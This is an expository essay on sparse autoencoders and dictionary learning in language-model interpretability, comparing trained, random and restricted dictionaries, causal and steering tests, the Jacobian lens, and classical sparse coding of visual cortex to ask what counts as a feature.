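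Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with another measure, how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models. They conclude that trained models may well have richer features that the usual scores fail to detect, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

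The activations of a random transformer have sparse structure inherited from language. An autoencoder that finds this structure has succeeded if the goal is only to describe data, but the result is a problem for anyone who treats an interpretable latent as evidence of something the model learned.

### Dictionaries held near random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model and restricted the autoencoder instead. Their experiments were mainly on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and used autoencoders with 73,728 latents. One version fixed the atoms at random directions and trained the other parameters. A "soft-frozen" version let each atom move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction was at least 0.8. A third version fixed the encoder's rows and trained the atoms and activation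 thresholds.

The restricted dictionaries had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The score is GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at identifying the passages that activated a latent, given a description of that latent, so guessing would give 0.50. These scores come from single runs.

The other measures covered reconstruction, classification and editing. For classification, the researchers selected the one or five latents most associated with a concept and trained a simple classifier on them. For editing, they trained a mask to choose which latents to copy from the code for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. These are the results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that picks the largest coefficients across a batch of inputs:

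| Dictionary | Variance explained | One latent | Five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder rows | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across 30 comparisons on two models, fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones in all 30. They were also significantly better at classification with one latent in 21 and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted dictionaries match the trained ones is therefore too strong.

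The soft-frozen atoms are also less random than the paper suggests when it describes their movement as "vanishingly small adjustments". An atom can change a lot while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction. If r is that direction and f is a feature direction orthogonal to it, the atom can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. A soft-frozen atom is unlikely to match a given feature exactly, but it can learn a substantial part of one.

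A more basic limitation of the interpretability scores is that they depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. When only the atoms are restricted, the encoder can still learn meaningful patterns, so a high score is expected. Fixing the encoder's rows is the more relevant control, and with those fixed, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 is therefore good evidence that the score doesn't test the atoms, but only weak evidence that random latents are as interpretable as trained ones.

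The editing result is the most troubling, because editing is a causal test. Soft-frozen atoms did as well as trained ones, and even completely fixed atoms allowed many successful edits. The trained mask can combine many latents, so an edit can succeed even if no single atom corresponds to a variable in the model. At a later layer of Gemma, every dictionary, trained or restricted, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished them.

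Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations and explicitly not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Their tests on artificial data support that reading. With 3,200 equally frequent features in 100 dimensions, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, while TopK found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the rest found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Because a feature's frequency in the data affects whether an autoencoder finds it, an autoencoder may miss a rare feature that the model depends on heavily.

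### Causal tests of latents

Bricken and colleagues tested the effects of individual latents in 2023 by removing a latent's contribution to the activation and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They also held latents at high values while the model generated text. The model normally continued a list of counting numbers with more numbers, but it produced Arabic text when they held a latent for Arabic script high. Templeton and colleagues did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

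These demonstrations show that the atoms' directions affect the output. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the response may be weak evidence of how the model uses the direction in ordinary text.

A task whose relevant properties are known provides a better standard of comparison. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov and colleagues (2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Knowing properties such as which names appear and which one is repeated, they built a dictionary directly from labelled examples and compared it with autoencoders. The autoencoders found interpretable features for the task, but the supervised dictionary gave better control of the model. Sometimes a feature with a slightly larger magnitude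 obscured one that mattered for the answer, as one would expect from an objective that rewards reconstruction.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) starts from the weights instead of example texts. It treats a feature as a pair consisting of the encoder row that reads from the activation and the atom that writes to it. Multiplying the row by the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate the latent. Multiplying the atom by the model's output weights shows which tokens the latent makes more likely. Multiplying the atom by the weights of the next attention layer shows whether the latent affects which positions the model attends to.

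A latent counts as "semantic" here if the ten tokens it is most associated with form a coherent group and a few of them dominate. In Gemma-2, about a quarter of latents met this criterion on the output side, though the share depends on the thresholds chosen. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output-side share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last layer, while the input-side share fell. Many early latents in Llama seem to respond to words without directly promoting any, so a description of the texts that activate them may be a poor guide to their effect on the output.

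To check these predictions, Liu and Deng set one latent at a time to zero on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of its top token. They compared each semantic latent with a non-semantic one from the same layer and position that had an equally large contribution. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic ones.

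This is much stronger evidence that a latent influences the model's output than an accurate description of the latent is. But the result is less surprising than it looks, because the method picks the token the atom already points towards. The score would have to change even if later layers passed the atom's contribution straight through. The experiment shows that the contribution survives those layers, but not that they use the latent's value in any further computation. It also tests each latent only where it is most active.

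### Training a dictionary on behaviour

One response is to train the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted the reconstruction x̂ into the model and ran the remaining layers. Their objective combined a penalty on the difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones with the usual penalty on active latents. An error in x̂ is therefore penalised only if it changes the model's predictions.

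In the notation of the earlier example, suppose a direction d has high variance but r·d is close to zero. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations can lower its error by devoting latents to d, but one trained to preserve the model's behaviour gains almost nothing from doing so. These latents might all be good features of the data, but counting them would misrepresent what the model uses. Braun and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on behaviour needed fewer active latents to preserve the same performance.

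A reconstruction trained to match the model's output could lead to the right prediction through a different computation than the original activation does. The atoms would then describe that computation instead of the original one. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version that had to match the activations in later layers. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes a related approach that does not train an autoencoder on behaviour. The method removes directions that are irrelevant to later computation and orders the rest by their effect on the next layer.

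### Directions defined by their effect on the output

Gurnee and colleagues dispensed with dictionary learning altogether in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over about a thousand texts to get a matrix J. If u_w is the vector that the model uses to score word w as the next token, then

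d_w = Jᵀu_w

is the direction in which a small push most increases the score of w, on average, now or later in the text. There is one such direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such sensitivities.

The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, so these directions form an overcomplete dictionary. For a given activation, Gurnee and colleagues look for the best nonnegative combination of a few directions, usually at most 25, using gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit. This gives a less redundant list of words than taking those with the highest scores, because a direction is less likely to be included when others already account for the same part of the activation.

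To test whether the model uses these directions, they exchanged pairs of them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, but it does appear among the words that the lens scores highest at intermediate layers. Let c_spider and c_ant be the coefficients that best fit the activation using only those two directions. The exchange is

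x′ = x + (c_spider − c_ant)(d_ant − d_spider),

which leaves everything outside the plane of the two directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, the exchange produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answers. If the direction for "ant" had worked only because it contained some of the direction for "6", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

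A further experiment started from directions obtained without the lens. The researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept, such as China, and subtracted the average for all concepts. They then split each resulting direction into a sparse combination of lens directions, with 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, they exchanged each part separately:

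| What the researchers exchanged | Intended new answer |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Sparse part of the concept directions | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept directions | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens coefficients held at their original values | 6% |

A small part of the representation therefore has most of the effect on these answers, and the rest affects them mostly by changing that part in later layers. An autoencoder that minimises squared error would give the rest more weight.

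The model can also use the same direction for several purposes. Exchanging the "France" direction for the "China" direction correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The French legal text latent could not provide this kind of evidence, because the change has to produce different correct answers to different questions. Such exchanges succeeded far less often over a wider range of questions, in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change. Most failures involved concepts whose directions were only weakly present before the change.

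The lens also misses features that the model uses. In a passage of fixed-width text, changing the lens directions for the number of characters changed the count the model stated, from 46 to 65 in one example, but not where it broke the line. The earlier work on line breaks showed that the model uses a curve of character counts for that decision. So the same information can exist in two forms with different uses, and a method that looks for directions tied to words finds only one of them.

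*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the multi-step results compelling evidence that models store intermediate variables. The reviewer considers the lens a noisy approximation to those variables, since many concepts don't correspond to a single token, and doesn't consider it more canonical than autoencoders or probes. A partial reproduction on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, gave less clear results. For some prompts, swapping the intermediate concept was about as effective as swapping the answer.

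### What a sparse coding theorist would recognise

These dictionaries all lead to sparse codes, but different things determine their atoms.

| Dictionary | What determines the atoms | What determines the code |
|---|---|---|
| Classical sparse coding | Reconstruction and sparsity | A solver |
| Standard autoencoder | Reconstruction and sparsity | A trained encoder |
| Fixed random atoms | Chance | A trained encoder |
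| Behavioural autoencoder | Effect on the model's predictions, and sparsity | A trained encoder |
| Jacobian lens | The model's average sensitivity to small changes | A solver |

A sparse coding theorist would find the standard autoencoder the most familiar, even when it is trained on a transformer with random weights, because it learns atoms from data to describe those data. Fixed random atoms would not surprise the theorist either, since compressed sensing relies on random dictionaries. Engineers also used hand-designed wavelets to represent photographs for years without claiming to have found the wavelets in the data.

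Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, the Jacobian lens solves for a sparse code for each activation, as classical sparse coding does. But its combinations account for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain, so x ≈ Dz is a very poor approximation. Classical sparse coding treats whatever the atoms leave out as noise, but here that remainder includes most of what the language model represents, such as the character counts that determine the line breaks.

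The lens directions also began as readouts. The product d_w·x estimates how strongly the activation x favours word w, so d_w corresponds to a receptive field. Using d_w as an atom assumes that the same vector also describes what the model writes. Garg and colleagues showed that the vectors for reading and writing a feature can differ when features overlap. The successful exchanges suggest that the assumption is often good enough, though errors in it may explain some of the failures.

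A similar demand applies to models of V1 only when they are used to make claims about the brain. The hypothesis that V1 holds a sparse code is such a claim. Olshausen and Field learned their atoms from images alone, so recordings from neurons were an independent check. An autoencoder learns its atoms from the same activations it is supposed to explain, so a good fit is much weaker evidence.

Recordings alone cannot show that the brain uses a feature. Tang and colleagues could identify images from the responses of V1 neurons, but that shows only that the information is present, as a probe does for a language model. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome intervened in a monkey's area MT, a later visual area, by stimulating groups of neurons that responded most strongly to motion in one direction. This shifted the monkey's judgements towards that direction. The experiment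 closely resembles steering, except that the electrode acts on cells that exist regardless of the researcher's choice of dictionary. Intervening on a latent changes the activation along a direction that the autoencoder supplied, and other directions might have worked just as well, as they did when Korznikov and colleagues edited facts with soft-frozen atoms.

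## What would count as a shared notion of a feature

Shifting a language model's activation in the direction of an atom can change what the model writes, whereas an atom learned from photographs has no effect on the photographs. Whether this makes them different kinds of object depends on what calling something a feature implies. Researchers disagree about that, partly because some use the word for a component of a system and others for what the component represents.

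### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace this confusion to two aspects of a representation that philosophers distinguish. The vehicle is the internal state or signal whose function is to encode something. Vehicles affect one another and eventually produce the system's behaviour. The content is the external condition that a vehicle represents, such as a curve in a picture or positive sentiment in a text.

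The content of the Golden Gate Bridge latent is the bridge. The best candidate for the vehicle is the part of Claude 3 Sonnet's activation that lies along the latent's atom, provided later layers respond to it. The latent itself can't be the vehicle, because it belongs to the autoencoder, and the model runs without the autoencoder.

The formula is the same in both cases, but x stands for different things. In the model of V1, x is the image, so an atom such as an edge is a pattern in the content that the cells represent. In a language model, x is the activation, so an atom is a pattern in the vehicle, meaning the activity that represents the content. The closest counterpart of a language-model atom in the brain would be a pattern of activity across many neurons.

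Two systems can represent the same thing by different means. For example, a cell in V1 and a direction in an image model might both represent a vertical edge, so similar labels are weak evidence that two features are the same kind of object.

Content is also hard to establish. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. It could be the inputs that produce it, the outputs it leads to, or its relations to other vehicles. Being able to predict a property from a network isn't enough to show that the network represents it. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which probes for castling rights scored 0.89 on a chess model with random weights, even though nothing in the network had the function of tracking castling rights. The probes scored well because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript.

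### One set of hidden variables

Klindt and colleagues come closest to the view that there is only one kind of feature. They suppose that every picture or text arises from a long, sparse list of latent variables z, where one entry might be 1 if an elephant is present and 0 otherwise. A nonlinear process turns z into data, and a network turns the data into an activation. If the two steps together amount to a linear map D, the activation equals Dz, and sparse coding can recover z. They say that researchers already use many names for z, including "sources" in signal separation, "concepts" in psychology, and "features" in both neuroscience and interpretability.

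This view would explain why one method works on such different systems. If networks and brains both invert the process that produced the data, they should end up with the same variables. Klindt and colleagues cite a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify objects represents the latent variables linearly at the global optimum. The view also accounts for arithmetic with activations. If we take the activation for "pink ball", subtract the one for "ball" and add the one for "elephant", the result is close to the activation for "pink elephant".

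But the theorem assumes as many dimensions as latent variables, which excludes superposition, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. They also call the assumption of a data-generating process "somewhat controversial", and suggest that z could be extracted from the data instead of producing it. That version still assumes an invertible map between z and the data, apart from noise that both the map and the network ignore.

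A bigger problem for a single notion of a feature is that their account doesn't fit the original case, sparse coding of images. They point out that adding a picture of an elephant to a picture of a pink ball gives a blurry mixture, not a picture of both. Photographs are therefore not linear mixtures of the latent variables, and sparse coding on pixels shouldn't recover them. Small patches may have simpler latent variables, such as edges, but objects in a patch still hide one another, so the sum is only approximate there too.

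Even in activations, a sum of latent variables can't be the whole representation. The directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum whichever shape is blue, so a network that can tell a blue triangle and a red square from a red triangle and a blue square must represent more than these four properties. Klindt and colleagues mention this binding problem as an open question.

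Joshi and colleagues, including Klindt, are more cautious about what recovery would prove. They treat identifiability as a claim about what the evidence can determine, not about which entities exist. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method with a valid guarantee may still recover only their combination. So what counts as one variable depends partly on which variations researchers can observe.

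### One estimation problem

Nelson and colleagues avoid the question of hidden variables by treating sparse autoencoders as "statistical estimators for the classical dictionary learning problem", without assuming that the atoms mean anything. They also describe the history of sparse coding as the study of when signals have a stable sparse decomposition, regardless of how it is interpreted. That description is accurate for the engineers who used dictionaries to compress images, but less so for Olshausen and Field, who compared their atoms with cells, or for Lewicki and Sejnowski, who treated theirs as sources.

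Researchers can test this position without knowing the true concepts, by training an autoencoder several times and comparing the atoms and codes. If the runs give different results, they can't all have found the one true dictionary, so any stronger claim requires consistent results across runs.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that they have found something the model learned. Joshi and colleagues distinguish an estimator, which is a procedure, from an estimand, the quantity that would answer the researcher's question. The estimand here is only the dictionary the procedure would settle on with unlimited data. Two runs on a transformer with random weights could agree perfectly, and by this standard they would do as well as two runs that agreed about something a model had learned. The two fields share a statistical problem, but their solutions to it may still be different kinds of object.

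### A further claim about the model

Shi and colleagues accept that sparse coding and dictionary learning on language models share a formula. They say the difference is that researchers who learn a dictionary for activations also claim that it estimates a representation inside the model. That claim needs separate evidence. This position explains why theorems from one field apply in the other, while conclusions about individual features often don't.

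The further claim, that the features are part of a system's own representation, separates two uses of sparse coding, and both fields contain examples of each. The hypothesis that V1 holds a sparse code makes this claim about the brain. Arora and colleagues derived word senses from vectors that a model had learned, years before anyone trained an autoencoder on a large language model.

It also presupposes that the model has one representation to estimate. Williams and colleagues question this by comparing neural networks to life, which biologists study at the level of ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. They suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. On that view, when a larger dictionary splits one latent into several, this needn't be a problem, because "French" and "French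 legal text" could both be legitimate units for different purposes.

This is a reasonable defence of dictionaries that differ in detail, but it doesn't justify every split. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of sparsity penalties, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scores better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two latents, even though the data have no finer level of organisation for the extra latents to describe. The comparison with biology also doesn't justify disagreements between dictionaries of the same size that result from their random seeds.

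Barez and colleagues build the further claim into their definition, since a feature has to affect behaviour as well as predict a concept. The concept has to be a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, though it doesn't need a human description. (They also say that they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, so the status of a pattern that no human has named is unclear.)

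Their definition doesn't require sparsity or good reconstruction. A feature can be a curved surface instead of a direction, and it doesn't have to be unique. They note that a direction which makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

Yet the same review presents sparse autoencoders as a modern algorithm for sparse dictionary learning, with activations as the signal. The two statements are compatible because the method is the old one, but its output counts as a feature only after passing tests that are not part of the method. An edge atom can't pass these tests on photographs alone, because they involve changing a system's behaviour and photographs don't have any.

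### Useful whatever the atoms are

For some purposes the status of the atoms may not matter. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most valuable for discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have specified in advance. They contrast this with acting on known concepts, where results have been poor. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used latents did no better than those that used the original activations. In another, with 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than latents at making a model mention a given concept.

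Information lost in reconstruction can't fully explain the poor classification results, although Peng and colleagues attribute them to it. A simple classifier sometimes does better with less information in a more convenient form, as one did by a small margin with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' sparse codes.

Discovery is a different task. Suppose a newspaper wants to know which qualities of a headline attract readers. An autoencoder trained on headlines produces a list of candidates, including latents for protest and for direct requests to the reader. A researcher picks out the latents that predict clicks, describes them in words, and tests the descriptions on new headlines. The latents themselves are no longer needed at that stage. If the hypothesis about requests survives the test, it doesn't matter whether the language model used the corresponding direction or whether training with another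 seed would have found it.

The status of atoms matters for some uses of autoencoders, and Peng and colleagues don't deny this. They also recommend autoencoders for finding out which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. A new set of headlines can't test that kind of finding, because the atom has to correspond to something in the model, and an atom can be a useful source of ideas without doing so. The seed also matters for discovery if the researcher wants a complete list, since a concept that one run misses never becomes a hypothesis.

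In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish learning about a model from learning about the world through a model. A mechanism found in a model is only a source of hypotheses about the world, and these need independent evidence.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels by the evidence each requires. The right-hand column compares these levels with the claims of classical sparse coding.

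| Level | What it asserts | Did classical sparse coding claim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature's value from x better than a guess that ignores x | Yes, when atoms are causes |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the value to a stated accuracy | Sometimes, but with more sources than channels the values could be partly guesses |
| Identification | The atoms match the true directions, up to order, sign and scale | Yes, in tests with known ingredients and in the uniqueness theorems |
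| Functional substitution | The system behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces x | Only by analogy, when a viewer sees a compressed image |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | No |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it | In part, since the V1 model predicted how cells should interact |

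The classical claims thus depend on what an atom is supposed to be. Engineers who wanted short codes needed almost none of these levels. Lewicki and Sejnowski needed identification. Olshausen and Field went further in one respect with their hypothesis about V1, because they learned the atoms from images and then made predictions about cells. But they did not study any animal's behaviour, so the question of causal deployment did not arise.

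Shi and colleagues warn that meeting one level doesn't guarantee meeting the one before it. Lewicki and Sejnowski identified the directions of four sources that they couldn't fully read out, which is identification without accessibility. Shi and colleagues also cite an artificial test in which 22 atoms closely matched true features. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the corresponding latents stayed inactive whenever their feature was present, and in a degraded one up to 17 did. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, however accurate its atom is, but adding its atom to the activation can still change the output.

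Substitution is also possible without faithfulness, as with autoencoders that preserve a model's predictions but route the computation differently.

It is also difficult to replace a model's layers completely with latents. Transcoders are sparse networks trained to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers instead of rebuilding an activation. When a transcoder with 10 million latents replaced these layers in an 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output still passed through the errors, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An explanation that used only the latents would therefore leave out a great deal.

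Causal deployment requires an effect through the claimed pathway, and a change in the output doesn't show this by itself. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but permanently destroying the region causes problems that later disappear. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the first experiment alone exaggerates the region's role. Language models have a similar complication, because later components sometimes compensate when researchers remove an attention head.

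### Five criteria

The levels don't settle whether two features are the same kind of object, because they leave out the shape of a feature and the way its coefficient is computed. Combining them with the differences between the two fields gives five criteria:

- Form: the feature is one atom with one coefficient, in a sum x ≈ Dz that has few nonzero terms.
- Inference: the coefficient is the one that a solver would find for the same x and D.
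- Uniqueness: independent runs find the same atom and activate it on the same inputs.
- Use: the system that holds x responds to the coefficient in the way it should if it computes with that variable.
- Content: the coefficient tracks a property that someone can specify without mentioning x, including on new inputs.

Much of the disagreement comes from choosing different criteria. Klindt and colleagues require their hidden variables to meet the criteria of form, uniqueness and content. Nelson and colleagues require form and uniqueness. For the headline study, Peng and colleagues need content and a list short enough to search. Barez and colleagues define a feature by use and content alone. So these researchers could agree on every fact about a latent and still disagree about whether it is a feature.

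Use and content aren't fully independent. Williams and colleagues hold that a representation's function is to encode information and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. On their view, an unused direction has no content in the strict sense, however well it tracks a property. The criterion above is deliberately weaker, because otherwise nothing in a dictionary learned from photographs could meet it.

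Researchers can measure content best when they know the relevant properties. In the chess study that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers scored how well single latents classified board properties. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries from a random network and 0.98 for linear probes on the trained model. The random network's low score shows that the trained model's latents reflect something it learned. The probes' higher score shows that many properties that linear probes could easily read from the activations had no good single latent.

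### Five cases

The cases below are an edge atom from photographs, one of Arora and colleagues' word senses, a latent that passes causal tests, a latent from a transformer with random weights, and one of the ten latents that describe the curve of character counts.

| Case | Form | Inference | Uniqueness | Use | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge atom | Yes | Yes, a solver computes it | Probably only as a family of edges | None in a photograph, possible in V1 | An edge at one place and angle |
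| Word sense | Yes | Approximately, by a greedy solver | Depends on assuming that words share directions | None, because the word vector is the end product | Often a dictionary sense |
| Latent that passes causal tests | Yes | Approximately, by a trained encoder | Not guaranteed | Yes, if the tests rule out overlapping directions | Usually, but needs checking |
| Latent from a random network | Yes | Approximately, by a trained encoder | Possible | It affects the output but has no learned function | Often a single word |
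| Piece of a curve | The latent does, the curve doesn't | Approximately, by a trained encoder | Doubtful | The model uses the whole curve | A range of counts |

All five cases have the right form, at least for the individual latent or atom, so form does little to distinguish them. Some use a solver for inference and others use an encoder, but this is a difference of method that a researcher could remove by running a solver on the autoencoder's atoms. The interesting differences are in the last three columns.

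Considered only as a description of photographs, the edge atom has more in common with the latent from a random network than with the latent that passes causal tests. The edge atom describes lines in photographs, and the random network's latent describes words in a text. Both regularities were already in the data, so neither the atom nor the latent is evidence of anything a system has learned to use. Olshausen and Field needed nothing more from the edge atom to describe photographs.

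The random network also shows that a simple ablation test is not enough to meet the criterion of use. The test would find an effect, because random weights still pass changes in the activation on to later layers. But training has not given those weights any function, so the latent plays no part in any task. A better test is whether a change produces the particular results that the latent's supposed content predicts, as when exchanging "France" for "China" led Claude to give the right capital, language and continent.

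Word senses are an intermediate case. A model learned the word vectors, and there is a theory of why each vector should be a weighted sum of senses, whereas there is no such theory for photographs. But GloVe has no later layers that could use the senses in a vector. If someone passed the same vectors to a network that had to translate "tie", that network could use the directions even though the atoms hadn't changed. Whether a direction is used therefore depends on the rest of the system, and we can't determine it from the dictionary alone.

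The edge atom and the piece of a curve probably fail the uniqueness criterion for the same reason. Each is one sample from a continuous or nearly continuous range, and another run may yield different points, so the whole range is the more stable object. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the curve can be a feature even though each of the ten latents is only a fragment of it. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis for similar reasons.

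Only a latent that passes causal tests could meet all five criteria. It is hard to tell how many do, because the evidence comes from separate studies. Paulo and Belrose measured how many latents reappear with a different seed, but Templeton and colleagues steered individual latents in a different model, so their results can't be combined to estimate how many latents are both stable and used by the model. That would require running the tests on the same latents, including the comparison with a solver and the inputs that separate "French" from "French and legal".

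The row for the edge atom would change if V1 does hold a sparse code. A cell's activity would then carry the coefficient, and later areas could use it. The edge would be the content, and the cell's activity would be the vehicle. That would make the edge atom much more like a latent that passes causal tests, whose content might be the French language and whose vehicle would be a direction across thousands of neurons. One vehicle would still involve a single cell and the other many neurons, but if each had the right effects on the rest of its system, that difference would matter about as much as whether a computer stores a number in one place or spreads it over several.
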